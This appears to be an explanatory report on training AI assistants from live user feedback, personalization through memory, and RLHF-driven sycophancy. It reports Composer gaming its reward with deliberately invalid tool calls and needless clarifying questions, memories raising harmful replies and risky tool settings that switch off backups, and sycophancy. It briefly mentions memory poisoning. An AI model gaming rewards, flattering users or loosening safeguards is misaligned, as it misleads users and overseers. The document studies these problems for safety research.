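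### Cursor's five-hour loop

The company behind the code editor Cursor has released new versions at that pace, and its loop is the best-documented case of a product that trains on live reactions within hours. However, Cursor is a coding assistant, and the company reported all the figures itself.

Cursor began with Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit as she types. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how a keypress becomes a score. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for showing a suggestion is

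0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model gains by speaking up only when that chance exceeds 25 percent. Those two numbers determine how often the assistant interrupts people. The model that Cursor trained with a more elaborate version of this score made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, but Cursor needs on-policy data, meaning data on the current model's own suggestions, because the standard formula for calculating how to change the weights holds only for those. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new model and collect users' reactions to it before updating it again. In 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

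Outsiders have reproduced the method but not the result. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source copy of the loop. Each request produces only one suggestion and one label, so its developers couldn't use algorithms that compare several replies to the same prompt. They also left out the penalty for moving away from a reference model. To keep the model from forgetting what it knew, they used a small learning rate, which makes the changes to its weights small at each step. The model's test score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10. But a language model took the place of the programmers and supplied the scores, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can raise scores from a consistent judge, not whether it helps real people.

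In March 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts them into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. The company then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Composer can change several times a day.

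In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, which matters because the gains, though plausible, are small. Whether an edit stays is also an imperfect measure of quality, since an edit with a bug can remain in a program for months.

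### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Composer works by issuing tool calls, which are instructions to do things like read a file or run a command. To clean its data, Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. This effectively gave invalid calls a reward of zero, whereas a real attempt at a task Composer was likely to fail would probably earn a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to issue invalid calls on such tasks. Jackson and colleagues call this deliberate, but training can produce this behavior without any intention, simply because it is rewarded more than trying. They fixed the problem by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as negative.

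The other trick was harder to recognise because programmers often want an assistant to ask clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. The reward never made another question a worse choice than an edit, and the rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function, without publishing the details.

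At Meta, the opposite happened with questions. Both versions that Han and colleagues trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Nie and colleagues found a likely reason in their own data. Users skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying reply and save it for the final answer, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups favours long answers over questions. How often an assistant checks what its user means can therefore depend on which replies people happen to rate.

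### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on live use, but is more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their software to work and complain when it doesn't, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

Much of this argument depends on a condition that Composer's developers state, that the reward truly captures what users want. Both of Composer's tricks appeared because it didn't. The developers say they discovered the one involving clarifying questions through monitoring, which showed a falling edit rate, rather than through a wave of complaints. Still, the argument is persuasive for programming, because code that doesn't run usually fails within minutes, in front of the person who asked for it.

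Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when users can't see that a model has failed. He gave small models a day's tasks, collected simulated users' reactions and trained each model overnight on the attempts that a separate judge model had accepted. In a customer-service test, the customers saw the conversation but not the company's database, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had changed their booking or order. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80 percent of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

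In a shopping test, one version of the judge misclassified users' polite ways of giving up as approval, even though the simulated users knew the outcome. Three of the five models trained on its judgments collapsed. A stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, it kept four of five models close to the level of models trained on the true outcomes, but those four later declined. Across 97 two-week runs, models with a larger share of failures among their training examples tended to end up worse (a rank correlation of −0.81).

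These models were tiny, their users were simulated, and each model learned alone instead of sharing weights with millions of others, so the percentages won't apply to a commercial assistant. The mechanism probably will, since a reaction can't contain information that the user never had. Cursor's claim therefore holds for failures that users soon notice. A tenant sees at once that a letter is too long. She may not find out for a month that it cites the wrong deadline, and she may never find out that the assistant failed to mention a scheme that would have returned her deposit.

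Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. For a personal assistant, that depends on whether anyone checks the result.

### Who reacts, and how often

Most users rarely rate an assistant's responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 programmers at Google who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The programmers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent, and 2 percent of conversations contained a rating. Heart reactions at Meta AI were rarer, at about 0.1 percent of messages.

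Users who react aren't a random sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs ratings of Anthropic's Claude, warns that people may be more likely to rate a reply that was notably helpful or notably bad. Suppose an assistant gives 800 good replies and 200 bad ones. If 1 percent of the good replies get a thumbs-up and 10 percent of the bad ones get a thumbs-down, the developer sees 8 likes and 20 dislikes, which is a 29 percent approval rate for an assistant that does well 80 percent of the time.

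*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) simulated selection bias in user ratings on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the true quality. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on how lopsided the simulated feedback was. A statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when given rough figures for how often thumbs-ups arrive and how far thumbs-downs outnumber them. Without those figures, similar models were off by 22 to 33 points. The paper also cites a real product whose ratings suggested 34 percent quality when the true figure was 83 percent, but that example comes from Morandi and Viswanathan's own earlier publication, so it adds little independent support.

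In training, a wrong average is a smaller problem than reactions that cluster in certain kinds of conversation, which are much harder to correct for. If unhappy users were ten times as likely as happy ones to click in every kind of conversation, a developer could give each like more weight, as in KTO. Han and colleagues found hearts concentrated in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. After a model was trained on them, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Someone asking about a deposit contributes little to this signal but still gets the more effusive model it produces.

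Reward models can also exploit the clustering. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions differed so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a model could predict ratings by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the reply. Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where pleasantries are common, and the mood earlier in a chat influenced the predicted score for its latest reply. For these reasons, and after the failure of version 12, the team did not use predicted reactions as a direct reward.

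A developer can try to correct for some topics being rated more often than others by weighting each topic by its share of ordinary traffic. This works if, within a topic, users' decisions to rate don't depend on the quality of the reply. Morandi and Viswanathan call that a strong assumption, and it fails whenever annoyed users rate more often.

Implicit feedback provides a larger sample than explicit ratings. Nam and colleagues used a language model to read the tone of programmers' next messages and found a positive or negative signal in about 8 percent of turns, more than 13 times the rate of button presses. Negative signals outnumbered positive ones by roughly seven to one, and the automatic labels matched human judgement in 75 percent of the cases they checked. Even a correctly labelled complaint may have little to do with the quality of the reply. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*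 (2025), whose subtitle describes such feedback as "noisy as a learning signal", examines whether users' unclear prompts or the model's refusals could explain negative reactions.

About a third of the conversations that Nam and colleagues studied contained only one user message. With no follow-up message, a programmer who had got what she needed left the same record as one who had given up.

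## How does an assistant adapt to one person, and does that weaken its safeguards?

A shared model can't suit both a tenant who wants short answers and one who wants the law explained. To suit both, a developer has to keep separate notes or separate weights for each. In simulations, both methods learn simple preferences within about fifteen conversations. But adapting to a person can weaken an assistant's safeguards. Most of the evidence concerns memory, and it shows that harmless facts about a user can make an assistant more likely to help with harmful requests.

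### Questions before acting, corrections afterwards

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes PAHF, a method in which the agent stores everything it learns about a person as short notes in plain language. Each user has a separate list of notes, and the model's weights never change.

When a request arrives, the agent searches its notes for anything relevant. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the agent asks the user. For example, if she wants her favourite drink and there are Coke and Sprite on the table, the agent asks which she prefers and saves the answer before acting. If she objects afterwards, a language model checks whether her reply contains anything worth saving (a "thank you" doesn't) and, if so, condenses it into a note. The software then finds the most similar existing note. If the two are close enough,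 it replaces the old note with a merged one; otherwise it adds the new note to the list. This second channel, feedback after the action, grew out of Liang's 2025 proposal to show raters an outcome before they judge.

In the paper's example, a user, Kate, tells the agent on the first day that she likes Coke. On the second day she is sleepy, the agent brings Coke, and she explains that she prefers tea when sleepy. On the third day the agent brings tea, but she has switched to coffee and has to correct it again. On the second and third days the agent has no reason to ask, because its notes already contain an answer.

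Questions alone are not enough, because an agent asks when it lacks information, and an outdated note looks the same to it as a correct one. If it learns only from corrections, it has to make a mistake first, which is much more tolerable when ordering a drink than when booking a non-refundable flight.

Liang and colleagues make the argument precisely. Suppose a user makes T requests, a fraction γ of them are ambiguous, and her preferences change K times. Without questions, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to γT. If the agent asks k questions about each ambiguous request, and each question divides the possibilities evenly among m answers, that number shrinks to the order of γT/mᵏ. Without corrections, changes of preference cause mistakes in proportion to T, because the agent keeps acting on old notes. With them, each change costs about one mistake. An agent that uses both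 channels therefore makes mistakes on the order of

K + γT/mᵏ.

If a user makes 1,000 requests, 200 of them ambiguous, and changes preferences five times, an assistant that asks two questions with four possible answers each per ambiguous request would make about 18 mistakes (5 + 200/16), ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes that the user notices the first mistake after each change and reveals the right action.

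The researchers tested this with 40 simulated users who gave a robot household tasks and 20 who shopped online, with GPT-4o running the agent. Each agent learned a user's tastes, took a test without feedback, learned again after the tastes had changed, and took another test. The table shows the percentage of test tasks the agents got right.

| Agent | Household, original tastes | Household, changed tastes | Shopping, original tastes | Shopping, changed tastes |
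|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

Most of the improvement came from corrections. Adding questions raised the final scores by 0.5 to 3.4 points, and the smallest gain is within the margin of error. Questions helped more during learning, when they prevented many early mistakes. In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory, so outdated notes can be worse than none. In the shopping test, the same agent improved after the change but finished 11 points behind the agent that learned only from corrections.

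Real users would probably give less help than the program in the shopping test, which checked each wrong choice and named the exact feature that made it unsuitable. A person who gets the wrong camera might send it back without saying why.

### From "you should have checked the file first" to new weights

OpenClaw-RL, the training system also used to compare personal and general agents, changes the assistant's weights instead. A judge model uses the user's next message to score the previous reply as +1, 0 or −1. It does this several times, and the system uses the majority score. If the message contains a correction, the judge also writes a hint that guides training word by word.

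Suppose a user asks how much she spent on travel in March, and her assistant replies "You spent about £400" without opening the spreadsheet. She writes, "you should have checked the file first." The judge's majority vote is −1. Training on that score alone makes the whole reply less likely, but the score doesn't show whether the problem was the tone, the length or the unopened file.

Her message does, so the judge turns it into a hint such as "open the spreadsheet before answering". The software adds this hint to her original request and runs the same model again over the reply it has already written. At each position it compares two probabilities for the four words the model was most likely to write there: p, the original probability, and p_hint, the probability with the hint in view. The adjustment for a word is

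w × clip(ln p_hint − ln p, −1, +1),

where w is the word's share of the original probability among the four, and "clip" means that anything beyond −1 or +1 counts as −1 or +1.

Without the hint, the model might first have given "You" a probability of 0.60 and "Let" (as in "Let me open the file") 0.05 at the start of the reply. With the hint, these might become 0.10 and 0.50. The log probabilities change by −1.79 and +2.30, which clipping reduces to −1 and +1. If the four words together had nearly all the probability, the adjustments are about −0.60 for "You" and +0.05 for "Let". The next version is then much less likely to begin with an answer and slightly more likely to begin by opening the file, even without the hint.

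Scores and hints complement each other. Each hint contains more information than a score, but hints are less frequent because a message like "thanks, looks good" produces only a score. In the main experiment, training on both took an average of 10.3 sessions to match users' preferences, compared with 14.1 for scores alone and 29.7 for hints alone.

A poor hint can destabilise training, so the software compares several candidates and picks the one that changes the model's most likely words least. In a test with a larger model, picking at random took 16.1 sessions instead of 12.5. This selection steadies training but doesn't check whether the user was right. If she wrongly insisted that an old spreadsheet was the current one, her mistake would also become word-by-word guidance.

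### What 10.3 sessions measured

The users in this experiment were the simulated student, teaching assistant and teacher from the earlier comparison. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took until the model's first reply suited the user in three sessions in a row, before the user had mentioned any preference in that session. They ran five trials with a small model with four billion parameters and took every task from a collection of school mathematics problems.

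The average of 10.3 comes from one model that all three users trained together, so it doesn't measure how well a model adapts to one person. Sharing probably worked because the three used the model for different tasks, so the style could be determined from the request. If two users asked the same question but wanted answers of different lengths, their feedback would push the shared weights in opposite directions.

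The average rose to 15.0 sessions when each user had a separate model, about the same as the 15.1 needed by the memory system Mem0. For the student, memory was faster, at 13.4 sessions against 19.2. So the experiment gives little reason to train separate weights for each person, at least for preferences as simple as avoiding bold text or writing at least 100 tokens. Wang and colleagues measured how quickly the model learned and how well it did tasks, but they didn't test whether it still refused harmful requests.

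### Notes or weights?

The practical differences between the two methods matter more than a few sessions either way.

| | Notes in a memory | Weights trained for one person |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The user can read them, though not see how the model will use them | Only tests of behaviour show what the model has learned |
| Deletion | Remove one line | Discard the whole set, or retrain without the unwanted conversation |
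| Reversal | Restore the old note, if the software kept it | Return to an earlier saved version and lose everything learned since |
| Privacy | Anyone who gains access can read them, and they can turn up in unrelated replies | Hard to read, but also hard to prove that a detail is gone |
| Cost | Extra text to process with every request | Training, a judge model and storage for each person, but no extra text |

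Notes are easier to inspect, delete and reverse, which matters most when something goes wrong. But how easily they can be reversed depends on the software. PAHF overwrites an old note when it merges in a correction, so a developer would have to keep earlier versions to undo a mistaken correction.

In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2025), an independent writer on AI, argues that notes are not enough for the assistant he wants, one that emulates a single person's personality, values and preferences. He thinks that prompting a model with frozen weights will not produce a useful version, partly because the model can attend to only so much text at once. This is plausible for writing style or judgement, which would be hard to put into a list of notes. But Gwern calls the thesis only "possible", and existing experiments test much simpler things.

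Developers can also compromise by training weights for styles instead of for people. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained four small sets of extra weights for a shared model, one each for warm, impersonal, concise and thorough answers. A separate program reads the request and switches on one set or a compatible pair, such as warm and concise. No user needs their own weights, and the developer can test all eight options before release. The method suited users' preferences better than describing the style in the prompt, although language models wrote the feedback and judged the results. It also can't learn anything outside those eight options.

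For most personal assistants, notes seem the better choice for facts and changing preferences, perhaps alongside a small menu of styles. That makes it more important to know how notes affect an assistant's safeguards.

### Harmless memories, harmful requests

An assistant decides whether to refuse a request partly by inferring the user's purpose. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ordinary memories of a user change that inference. Its benchmark, PS-Bench, gives an assistant a history of conversations with one of ten fictional people about routines, hobbies, work and plans. None of the memories is harmful, and nobody has tampered with them.

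The researchers then sent requests from existing safety tests, in eight categories that include self-harm, financial crime, hate speech and abuse. They tested five models, each without memory and with each of five memory systems, which retrieved three notes per request. An automatic judge counted a reply as harmful if it accepted the request and gave usable details. Its verdicts closely matched human annotators' verdicts. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies, averaged over the categories.

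| Model | No memory | Lowest with memory | Highest with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 24.5 (A-Mem) | 29.3 (MemU) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 | 26.8 (Mem0) | 29.7 (A-Mem) |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 19.9 (Mem0) | 24.9 (MemU) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 14.0 (Mem0) | 22.2 (A-Mem) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 21.4 (Mem0) | 30.9 (LDAgent) |

The average rose in all 25 combinations, by 15.8 to 243.7 percent relative to the rate without memory. The larger percentages partly reflect low starting points. In absolute terms, the increases ranged from about 4 to about 22 percentage points. Some categories changed much more than the average. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful replies to 1 percent of the self-harm requests without memory and 39.8 percent with A-Mem.

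Guo and colleagues call the mechanism *intent legitimation*, in which memories make a harmful request seem to have an innocent purpose. In their example, an assistant without memory refuses a dangerous request involving fire, but one that retrieves notes about the user's hiking trips treats the request as a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions.

To test whether harmful replies increase simply because any extra text distracts a model from its safety training, the researchers added harmless conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble, depression or loneliness, and repeated the same harmful requests with GPT-4o. Harmful replies increased mainly in the categories related to the added theme and stayed level or fell elsewhere, a pattern that distraction alone wouldn't produce.

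They also rewrote the requests to fit each person's life, without using any of the usual tricks for getting round a refusal. With Qwen3-235B, the rewritten requests were about as successful as the originals when the assistant had no memory, but much more successful when it did. The increase was largest for Deborah, a character who had lost people close to her and relied on the assistant emotionally, even though her bereavement and dependence ought to be reasons for more care. It was small for Evan, whose conversations were mostly about daily routines.

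Measurements inside Qwen3-8B fit this explanation. The model represents each request internally as a long list of numbers, and harmful requests usually lie some distance from harmless ones. When the researchers added memories, the representations of harmful requests shifted towards the harmless side. We would expect this if the memories had changed the requests' apparent purpose, but it doesn't prove that the shift caused the harmful replies.

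Memory design clearly affects safety, but it is less clear which design is safest. Guo and colleagues conclude that abstract notes do less harm than detailed records of events, mainly because Mem0, which stores abstract notes, had the smallest increase for four of the five models. With GPT-4o, however, A-Mem had the smallest increase, and it stores detailed records. LDAgent was the second safest system with Qwen3-8B but the least safe with DeepSeek-V3.2. Developers therefore can't assume that a memory system that was safe with one model will be safe with another.

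Personal context should sometimes change an answer, since a pharmacist who asks about lethal doses may have a good reason. But the safety tests contain requests that a model should refuse from anyone, and personal details such as a fondness for hiking don't show that the user has a good reason. The benchmark has other limits. The people and many of their conversations are fictional, each harmful request is a single message, and the assistants had no tools. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were also old by 2026.

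### When memory search finds the wrong note

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and an assistant with tools. They trace several problems to the way memory systems choose notes. The software converts the request and each stored note into lists of numbers, q and v, that represent their meaning, and calculates

similarity = (q · v) / (|q| |v|).

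This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and it is close to 1 when they are about similar things. The notes with the highest values go into the model's input. The formula doesn't measure whether a note is appropriate. If the tenant asks for help with an email to her manager about taking a morning off for a court hearing, the closest note might be about the mornings she takes off for therapy.

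Zhang and colleagues tested three memory systems and OpenClaw, the personal agent that OpenClaw-RL trains, for three kinds of failure. In the first, *cross-domain leakage*, a memory from one area of life affects an unrelated task, as when a medical condition influences a work email. In the second, the assistant agrees with a belief in its notes when the question calls for an objective answer. In the third, the user's everyday traits, such as impatience, change a tool's settings, for instance by switching off checks, logs, approval steps or the ability to undo an action. The table gives OpenClaw's failure rates in percent. It has no leakage figure for OpenClaw without memory because there would be nothing to leak.

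| Model | Leakage, with memory | Agreement, without → with memory | Risky tool settings, without → with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79.5 | 30.5 → 88.0 | 31.4 → 40.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 | 18.0 → 51.0 | 54.3 → 65.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.0 | 25.0 → 33.5 | 48.6 → 62.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 → 8.5 | 28.6 → 37.1 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 35.5 | 20.0 → 42.5 | 45.7 → 82.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0 | 19.5 → 42.0 | 22.9 → 77.1 |

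Newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.1 leaked very little, but Gemini-3-Pro leaked more than the much older GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the safest tool settings of any model when tested without memory, but the second riskiest when tested with it. Risk also depended on the memory system, and all six models had less risky tool settings with OpenClaw than with the other three systems. Risk reached 97.1 percent for Gemini-3-Pro with Mem0.

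These percentages come from tests meant to provoke failures (200 each for leakage and agreement, 105 for tools), so they don't indicate how often an ordinary user would encounter one. GPT-4o-mini also judged the replies and may have misread some. Comparing the results with and without memory is more informative, because the same judge applied the same standard to both.

For an assistant that can send emails and spend money, the results on tool use are probably the most serious. If a draft mentions the tenant's therapy, she can see the mention and delete it. But if a note that she dislikes delays leads the assistant to delete files without keeping a copy, she won't find out until she needs one.

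Zhang and colleagues also measured how much a person could weaken refusals by deliberately planting misleading memories. This is a poisoning attack, unlike the failures in the table, which can happen without an attacker.

### Two repairs and what they cost

The obvious remedy, turning memory off, would remove the benefits too. Both groups of researchers tried to keep the notes and limit their influence.

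Guo and colleagues left the retrieved notes in place and added a step before the model answers. The assistant first picks out any notes that might make the request look legitimate. It then adds to the input a short reminder not to use personal information to justify or soften a request that raises safety concerns.

Zhang and colleagues intervened earlier, in the search itself. Their program, MemGate, has only nine million weights and sits between the stored notes and the assistant's main model. For each request and candidate note, it produces a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each of the 384 numbers that represent the note. The multipliers shrink the parts of the note that don't suit the task, and the software then recalculates the note's similarity to the request. A therapy note might then drop out of the results for a work email but still come up for a question about health. The researchers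 trained MemGate on 1,640 examples written by GPT-4o-mini, each pairing a request with one suitable and one unsuitable memory.

The next table shows results for both repairs with GPT-4o-mini. The last column gives the score, from 0 to 100, on LoCoMo, a test of whether an assistant can answer questions about past conversations. The two groups' scores are not directly comparable.

| Repair and system | Failure | Without memory | With memory | After repair | LoCoMo, before → after |
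|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder, MemOS | Harmful replies | 23.1% | 28.7% | 19.6% | 44.2 → 44.9 |
| Reminder, MemU | Harmful replies | 23.1% | 28.5% | 19.4% | 34.7 → 34.1 |
| Reminder, A-Mem | Harmful replies | 23.1% | 29.7% | 24.1% | 30.0 → 24.4 |
| MemGate, OpenClaw | Leakage | n/a | 27.0% | 3.5% | 38.9 → 40.8 |
| MemGate, OpenClaw | Agreement | 25.0% | 33.5% | 31.5% | 38.9 → 40.8 |
| MemGate, OpenClaw | Risky tool settings | 48.6% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 38.9 → 40.8 |

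The reminder barely reduced usefulness with two memory systems, but it lowered the score by nearly a fifth with A-Mem. Guo and colleagues suggest that the format of the stored notes may explain the difference. With MemOS and MemU, harmful replies fell below the rate without any memory, so the reminder must have done more than cancel the effect of the notes. It may have made the model more cautious in general, but LoCoMo doesn't measure whether this caution led the assistant to refuse harmless requests. GPT-4o-mini was also the model least harmed by memory, so the reminder would have to offset a larger effect in other models.

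MemGate removed most of the leakage but only about a quarter of the extra agreement that memory had caused. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest partly to the model's own tendency to agree, which filtering notes can't change. The effect on tool settings varied widely. With GPT-4o-mini, MemGate removed a little over half of the increase in failures. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it cut the failure rate from 77.1–91.4 percent, depending on the memory system, to 25.7–28.6 percent, close to the rate without memory.

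Overall usefulness rose slightly with MemGate, presumably because fewer irrelevant notes reached the model. But OpenClaw's score fell from 22.8 to 16.9 on questions that combine past conversations with general knowledge. The typical memory search also took 1.59 seconds instead of 1.47, which few people would notice.

Both repairs seem worthwhile, but neither is enough protection on its own. A developer also has to decide which behaviour should stay fixed regardless of memory or ratings.

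### What a user should be able to change

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, propose three layers of limits, in which a lower layer can never override a higher one. The law comes first and rules out material such as child abuse imagery and incitement to genocide for everyone. The provider's policies come second and cover lawful but contentious behaviour. Each provider decides, for example, whether users can have an assistant that makes offensive jokes or argues from the far left or far right. The user decides the rest, including writing style, reading level and what the assistant remembers.

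One argument for giving users wide control over how their assistant behaves is that few people shape its defaults. According to Kirk and colleagues, developers have typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people, working under guidelines from a few researchers. Those people can't represent the values and ways of speaking of hundreds of millions of users. Someone who writes in a minority dialect or has a disability may need an assistant to behave quite differently from its default. Kirk and colleagues also argue that control can give people a sense of ownership over a technology that otherwise decides things for them.

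Gwern goes further and argues that adapting to one person could improve security. An assistant that shares one person's values could screen that person's messages for fraud and propaganda. It should also be harder to hijack, since following a stranger's hidden instructions would make no sense given those values.

However, an assistant that shares its user's goals is trustworthy mainly to that user. Her landlord, employer and teacher don't have the same reason to trust it. Users also aren't always the best judges of their own interests, particularly when they are distressed, and people like Deborah may be most at risk. These are reasons to keep some behaviour the same for every user: refusing to help with serious harm, keeping other people's information private, and reporting truthfully what the assistant has done.

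The argument from user control can't justify the weaker safeguards in these experiments, because it rests on respect for people's choices and the users didn't choose the change. None of the fictional people in PS-Bench asked for weaker refusals, and an impatient user who dislikes long explanations hasn't asked the assistant to switch off backups. Their safeguards changed because of what the software inferred from their notes.

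A sensible rule would therefore let an assistant infer a user's tastes, such as reply length, tone and favourite airline, but require her explicit decision before removing any protection. She could still let it buy groceries without asking, up to a limit she sets, and could later withdraw that permission. The assistant should never infer such permission from a note that she is busy.

Refusals need a stricter rule, and one option is to let notes about a user make an assistant more careful but never less. The software could first judge a request without the notes. The notes could not then reverse a refusal, but a note about a recent suicide attempt could make the assistant more careful with a question about tablets. The pharmacist would lose some useful answers unless the provider could verify her profession. Inferring that someone is vulnerable also has risks. Kirk and colleagues list profiling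 and loss of privacy among the main dangers of personalisation, and an assistant that treated every sad conversation as a warning sign would soon become intrusive and unhelpful.

Developers can apply such a rule to notes because notes are separate from the model and the software can leave them out. Weights trained for one person can't be divided this way, since the same weights affect both tone and refusals. A developer could keep an unmodified copy of the shared model to judge requests, or test each person's version separately, though separate testing would be very hard with millions of users.

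## Why does training on approval make an assistant flatter and agree?

Filtering an assistant's notes only slightly reduced its agreement with users' beliefs, partly because models tend towards sycophancy even without notes. That tendency can develop even if no user asks for flattery, because training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong habit.

Suppose the tenant tells her assistant that her landlord has missed the legal deadline for returning her deposit and now owes her double. She has miscounted, and he has another week. The assistant could congratulate her and draft a demand for the money, or it could point out the mistake. The congratulations would be nicer to read, even though the correction would save her from sending an embarrassing letter.

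### From 55 percent to 76 percent

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace the bias toward agreement from people's ratings to the finished model. They cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that people are more likely to prefer a reply that matches the user's beliefs, even after allowing for how truthful it is. A rater may find such a reply kinder without sharing the belief, or may share the user's mistaken belief and think the correction is wrong.

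If raters choose the agreeable reply to the tenant 55 times in 100, the reward model has to assign scores that reproduce this weak preference. Under the usual formula, the agreeable reply then scores 0.2 points higher than the other.

RLHF trades this reward against drift from the reference model, at a cost set by β. The best possible solution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Here π_ref(y) is the probability of reply y under the reference model, π(y) is its probability after training, r(y) is its reward, and ∝ means "is proportional to". If the reference model would give the agreeable reply 30 percent of the time and the candid one 70 percent, and β is 0.1, the lead of 0.2 multiplies the agreeable reply's weight by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. Its new share is

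0.30 × 7.4 / (0.30 × 7.4 + 0.70) ≈ 0.76.

So the model gives a reply three-quarters of the time even though barely more than half of the raters preferred it. A stronger pull towards the reference model, with β at 0.2, would reduce that share to 54 percent, and a weaker pull, with β at 0.05, would raise it to 96 percent.

### The condition for amplification

A real model can word its agreement or its correction in countless ways, with different rewards. Shapira and colleagues deal with this by comparing two averages for a prompt that contains a false belief. M_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing replies that the reference model would write, and M_correct is the same average over its other replies. If the reference model agrees with probability p, training changes that probability by

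p(1 − p)(M_agree − M_correct) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over all replies. (They define β as the inverse of the β used here.) Everything in this expression except the difference between the two averages is positive, so agreement increases exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), a model that almost always corrects a particular mistake has little agreement for training to amplify. If the tenant's model had started by agreeing 1 percent of the time, the same reward lead would have raised that rate to only 7 percent.

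When β is large, optimisation is weak and the condition is simpler. Agreement increases if agreeing replies earn more reward on average. Under stronger optimisation, the few highest-scoring replies matter most. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, an unusually clear and tactful one, scores 3. Agreement has the higher average, so with β at 2 its share rises from 30 to 34 percent. With β at 0.5, its share falls to 7 percent because training strongly favours the tactful correction. Strong optimisation can also increase agreement if a rare piece of flattery scores very highly.

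Raters can choose agreement most of the time without the reward model learning to favour it. In the standard model of choices, the learned preference depends on the average log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing reply over a correcting one. If agreement wins 60 to 40 in nine kinds of comparison but loses 99 to 1 in a tenth, equally common kind, perhaps because the reply is obviously dangerous, raters choose agreement 54 percent of the time overall. But the average log-odds are about −0.09, so agreeing replies get slightly lower scores on average. This may be one reason why assistants resist some errors and give in on others.

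### What real reward models preferred

Shapira and colleagues tested how often the condition holds in practice. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess, or had the user challenge the model's answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts.

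On most prompts, then, the reward was higher for the correction. The researchers also tested whether this difference in reward predicts behaviour. They had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they chose from more replies, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward had been higher for agreement and decreased on the others. In a separate comparison, a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

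These results support the theory fairly well, with two reservations. The researchers produced the two kinds of reply by telling a model either to support the user's stance or to put accuracy first, so the reward models may have been responding partly to an encouraging tone. The largest reward model tested had about seven billion weights, and commercial ones are often much bigger.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes the prompt also rates the replies. This is the paper's most important claim for personal assistants. Raters who share a user's misconception tend to reward agreement with it, and users who rate replies to their own prompts always share it. If a tenant miscounts a deadline, for example, an annotator has no particular reason to have made the same mistake. If the conjecture is right, replacing annotators' ratings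 with users' ratings would make sycophancy worse even if both groups were equally careful.

### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief:

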